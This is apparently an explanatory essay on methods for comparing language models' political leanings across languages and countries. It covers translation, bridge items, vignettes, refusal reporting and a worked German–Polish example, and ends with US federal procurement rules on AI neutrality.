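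| Model A has a global score of −3 | dimensions, loadings and thresholds in every language and country | surveys of people in every country, tied together by bridges |

The first claim is the easiest to support, but it can still fail. Faulborn and colleagues found that two English questionnaires ranked the same models differently.

The claim about distance from the average voter needs only metric invariance. If a question makes all Poles sound more right-wing, that shift cancels out when the average voter's score is subtracted from the model's, provided the question shifts the model's score by the same amount.

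A global score also needs a weight for each language. A model that scores −5 in English and −1 in French gets −3 if the two languages count equally, but −4 if three quarters of its users write in English. Statistical methods can't determine which weighting is right, and neither average shows the four-point gap between the languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues advise evaluators to report each language separately, which is the better default.

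### Writing and translating the items

The first step is to define the construct by listing the policy areas it covers, such as taxes, redistribution, regulation and public ownership. People from each country then write items on the disputes that matter there. Without their help, it is easy to include an item that means something different in another country. Wiebke Breustedt studied trust in political institutions in 32 democracies and found the same two dimensions in only 19 of them, and only after leaving out trust in the civil service, whose responsibilities differ between countries (introduced in Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig, 2018, *Comparative Survey Analysis*).

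The European Social Survey translates its questions with a team method called TRAPD, after its five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work independently. In translating "The rich are too highly taxed" into French, one might write *les riches* and the other *les hauts revenus* ("high earners"). A reviewer who knows survey design discusses the differences with them, and an adjudicator makes the final choice. The team then tests the item on French speakers and records the reasons for its decisions.

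The older check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the French back into English and researchers compare the result with the original. This catches a missing "not" but often misses changes of tone. The second translator may well translate a harsh French verb for "spank" as plain "spank".

In a pretest, interviewers ask people what they understood by an item and why they chose their answer. Pretests are especially important when an evaluation covers few languages. Meitinger and colleagues point out that some statistical methods for explaining why invariance failed need a relatively large number of groups. With two or three languages, researchers have to rely mostly on people who can read the items to explain the failure.

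There is some evidence that careful translation works. In another study in the 2018 collection, Diana Zavala-Rojas had bilingual people answer questions about institutions, politics and the economy in both their languages. The measurements were largely equivalent, although the two versions didn't correlate perfectly. This is more encouraging for surveys of people than for evaluations of language models, which often change their answers when a researcher rewords a question in a single language.

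### Separating language from country

Researchers should then ask about each country's issues in each language. For Germany and Poland, this gives four conditions: German issues in German, German issues in Polish, Polish issues in German and Polish issues in Polish. A simple audit would compare only the first and last, so language and country would change at once.

Survey researchers can do something similar when a language is spoken in more than one country. Meitinger and colleagues' special issue includes a study of well-being that used data from France, Germany, and the French- and German-speaking parts of Switzerland. The full design is much easier with a model, because researchers can ask it about any country in any language.

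Another condition should name no country, since many users don't mention one. The model then has to infer the user's country from few clues, one of which is the language. A gap between languages that appears only in this condition probably reflects that inference. If the gap remains when the prompt names the country, the inference can't fully explain it.

### Calibrating on people

National items make a test relevant, but connecting it to another country's test requires bridges, which are items the two tests share. Some should be statements that make sense in both countries, and others should be vignettes or parties that respondents in both countries place on a scale. Using several kinds is safer, because researchers can't detect a fault that affects all the bridges equally. If the Polish for "agree" sounds weaker than the German, it will distort responses to every agree-disagree statement,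 but not the placement of an imaginary party on a scale from 0 to 10.

A sample of the public in each country then answers that country's items and all the bridge items. Researchers check whether the items form the same dimension in each country, compare the loadings and look for differential item functioning (DIF). They should reread any faulty item, then retranslate or drop it before testing a language model.

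Simulated people aren't yet a substitute for a survey, although having a language model simulate the public would be much cheaper. Chuyao Wang (2026), who is not the Wang behind *Clash of Languages*, tested such simulations in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 items from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the prompts gave only three demographic facts about each simulated person, the median correlation between real and simulated country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain. The models hardly reproduced the differences between individuals, which a test for DIF relies on. Both models were small, so larger ones may do better.

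In the same study, the model ranked countries backwards on some items when the scale consisted only of numbers, but not when the prompt named the ends of the scale in words. A multilingual test should therefore label its answers in words, and translators should translate the labels as carefully as the statements.

An item that works for people in both languages may still fail for models, so the DIF test should be repeated with models where enough are available. Dhar and colleagues tested models this way on ability tests and found that translation changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a typical item. They tested only difficulty, because loadings varied too much between languages to provide any anchors. If political items have the same problem, a difference in loadings can be mistaken for a difference in thresholds.

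Dhar and colleagues trace the instability to particular items rather than to whole languages, and suggest retranslating or removing those items. Questions on science were more stable than questions on business, the humanities and social science. This suggests that political items may also be less stable, because they depend on local context at least as much as questions in those three subjects.

### What bridges can do when the respondent is a model

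Bridges compensate for Germans and Poles answering different survey questions. A model can answer all of the questions, so it has no missing answers, but bridges are still useful because the surveys of people show which items mean the same thing in both countries. Researchers can compare the model's positions across countries on those items and use the others only for comparisons within one country.

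Bridges can't correct for a response tendency specific to the model. Suppose Germans and Poles use "agree" in the same way, but a model agrees with everything more readily in Polish. The bridges will pass every test on people and still produce a false shift between the model's German and Polish results. Balanced wording can expose that tendency. If the model instead picks the more right-wing answer in Polish however the item is worded, it's not clear that anything needs correcting, since the model may actually behave differently in Polish.

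Vignettes seem to offer a way around this. A researcher could describe a woman who wants slightly lower taxes on high incomes, then ask the model in French and in English how strongly she would agree that the rich pay too much tax. If the model chooses "strongly agree" in French and "agree" in English, it is probably using the labels or reading the statement differently in the two languages.

Vignette ratings show how a model uses the scale for its own answers only if response consistency holds, meaning that the model uses the scale the same way for itself as for the vignettes. There is reason to doubt this for chatbots, because developers train them to avoid taking sides, which affects their own answers but has little effect on how they classify someone else's opinion. A model could rate every vignette identically in French and English and still choose "neutral" for itself far more often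 in French.

Researchers could test the assumption of response consistency by asking the model for its view on a tax in its own words and, separately, for an answer on the scale. In a new conversation, they would present the written view as a stranger's opinion and ask the model to rate it on the same scale. If the model chose "neutral" for itself but rated its own text as "agree", response consistency fails, and the vignettes can't correct its answers. If the two ratings match in both languages, that would be moderate evidence for the correction. Without such a test, vignette ratings are useful for finding bad translations but not for adjusting scores.

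### Graders, refusals and reporting

If the model writes texts, the graders need the same scrutiny as the items. Lim and Röttger's check used different texts in each language. In a stricter check, a team would translate a few hundred texts and give both versions to the grader, whose scores should match apart from random error. Bilingual people should also grade a sample of both versions, in case the translators changed the tone.

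Researchers should report a model's refusal rate in each language alongside its average score. Suppose a model answers 75 percent of the questions in Polish and averages −0.3 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). If all the missing answers were −2, the full average would be about −0.7, and if they were all +2, it would be about +0.3. These are extreme cases, but they show that the −0.3 means little without the refusal rate. Researchers should also report which items the model refuses, because a chatbot that writes essays for a tax cut but declines to write them against it is slanted even if its completed essays are balanced.

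The report should then give a score for each language, together with its variation across runs, wordings and questionnaires. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that repeated runs are informative only with the model's randomness switched on, because otherwise the answers are nearly the same. They also recorded the exact model version for every answer, since a company can change a model without changing its name.

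Their data give a baseline for item-level agreement. When they reworded the English questionnaire, the five models' average answers to the original and reworded items correlated at 0.92. A correlation of 0.92 between English and French answers would therefore indicate no less agreement than rewording the English does. But a correlation doesn't change when all the answers shift by the same amount, so the averages need a separate comparison.

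### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to compare two chatbots, A and B, on economic policy in Germany and Poland. They write ten items, with answers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Four are bridge items, which are used in both countries: a higher top tax rate, more redistribution, privatising the railways and making it easier to dismiss workers. Three are used only in Germany, such as relaxing the constitutional limit on public debt, and three only in Poland, such as ending restrictions on Sunday trading. Each country's test therefore has seven items.

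The researchers first survey the public in both countries. In Poland, views on Sunday trading correlate with churchgoing and not with the other economic items, so the researchers drop that item. They can still use the other six to rank the chatbots on Polish issues.

In the surveys, Poles answer the railway item, one of the four bridge items, 0.6 points further right than Germans with the same economic position, though its loading is the same in both countries. Keeping it would put the Polish public 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 points too far right on the average of the four, so the researchers use only the other three to compare average positions between countries.

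Next, 200 bilingual people answer every item in both languages. Their average scores in the two languages differ by only 0.03 points, so scores can still be compared between languages. These comparisons don't need bridge items, because the researchers can give a chatbot the same German items in both languages.

Finally, the chatbots answer. They refuse almost nothing, and repeated runs and rewordings show that differences below 0.15 could easily be noise. On the three remaining bridges, the German public averages −0.2 and the Polish public 0.0. The chatbots score as follows:

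| | German issues, in German | German issues, in Polish | Polish issues, in German | Polish issues, in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Chatbot B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A is 0.2 points to the left of B on German issues in German, and the researchers can report that difference. The order reverses on Polish issues in Polish, but the gap is only 0.1 points, so they should report a tie.

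Chatbot A scores 0.3 points further right in Polish than in German, whichever country the items concern. The wording probably isn't the cause, since neither the bilingual people nor chatbot B shifted. The researchers can therefore say that A's answers depend on the language, but they would need to see the same shift in its essays before saying this about its behaviour in general.

Both chatbots are 0.2 points further right on Polish issues than on German ones. This comparison is much weaker because it uses only three bridges. One undetected fault as large as the railway item's would move the average by 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, which is the entire difference. The researchers shouldn't report this difference as a finding without more bridges.

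Comparing the chatbots' distances from the public is safer. In the national language, B is 0.4 points left of the average citizen in both countries, while A is 0.6 points left in Germany and 0.3 in Poland. Because this comparison needs only equal loadings, the researchers can bring back the railway item as a check if they have reason to think it shifts the chatbots' answers as much as the public's.

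A global score would average the four conditions, giving −0.55 for A and −0.50 for B. The two chatbots would look nearly the same, and the score would hide the clearest difference between them, which is that only A changes with the language.

### Objections

Most people don't need evaluations that are comparable across languages. A German voter wants to know how a chatbot treats German parties, and a test built on German elections can show that without bridges or Polish surveys. This is a good reason to begin with national tests, but they aren't enough for a developer who has to decide which languages need correcting, or for a country like Switzerland, where voters use several languages in the same referendum.

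An evaluation can be sound without perfect invariance, as long as the remaining faults are too small to overturn its conclusion. Requiring perfect invariance would be unrealistic, since even surveys of people rarely achieve it. In Breustedt's study, the strictest level held in only three countries. In the worked example, a fault of 0.6 in one of three bridges could explain a gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 0.5. Researchers can do this calculation for any result and report how large a fault would cancel it.

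A gap between languages may also be a good thing. Someone who asks in Polish whether taxes are too high probably wants an answer about Poland, and a chatbot that gives every country the American answer is not neutral. The crossed design helps show which gaps are justified. A difference between answers on German and Polish issues may be suitable adaptation, but a difference on the *same* country's issues is harder to defend, because only the user's language has changed. Factual questions leave even less room for adaptation, since at least one of two contradictory accounts must be wrong. Policy Genome found such a contradiction in a model's answers about whether Romania annulled an election.

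The hardest disagreement is about where neutral is. One standard is each country's own centre, such as its average voter or the midpoint between its main parties. By that standard, chatbot B treats Germans and Poles alike, because it is 0.4 points left of each public. By a single standard for all countries, the same scores put B slightly further right on Polish issues than on German ones.

A national standard accounts for differences between countries' debates, but it also reflects whatever shaped public opinion. Where a government controls the press, a chatbot at the national centre may repeat the government's line. A universal standard avoids this, but someone has to choose it, as Ozerov did for the test of Chinese models. The most workable compromise is probably to hold factual claims to one standard everywhere and to judge the balance between policy positions by each country's own debate.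 Some cases would still be hard to settle, because people also disagree about which questions are factual. An evaluator should at least state which standard the zero point represents.

### US federal requirements

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. An executive order of July 2025 set out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply them in a December 2025 memo. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), states that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

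This rule mainly concerns developers' intent, which a political probe does not measure because it tests model output. If a model leans further left in Spanish because of its training data, a test could detect the lean but would not show that anyone intended it.

At minimum, the memo requires a vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report problems. It doesn't require a political test. An agency that wants more may ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and methods, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo says comparisons across several languages will be necessary "in some instances", but doesn't specify which. Agencies may also ask about training abroad and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. This information could help explain differences in bias between languages, but can't measure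 them.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies only have to amend existing contracts where practicable. Hickok also notes that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, which the newer memo doesn't mention. The criticism is fair, but an independent evaluator would face the same problem as the vendors, because the newer memo doesn't define a scale or a centre.

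The rules have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, issued its own clause, effective October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", which partly answers Hickok's objection. Contractors also have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause is interim, and the law firm Wiley Rein expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

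The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract language that each military department can adapt. The OMB memo expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

These documents omit most of the design described above. GSA's seven-day rule, for example, depends on a measure of bias precise enough to distinguish a material increase from random variation, but the quoted terms don't specify one. Because most of their questions concern one country, federal agencies don't need a global test that allows comparison between party systems. For a public-facing chatbot that serves Americans in English and Spanish, an agency would need well-translated items on American issues, bilingual Americans to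 check them, and graders that apply the same standard in both languages.
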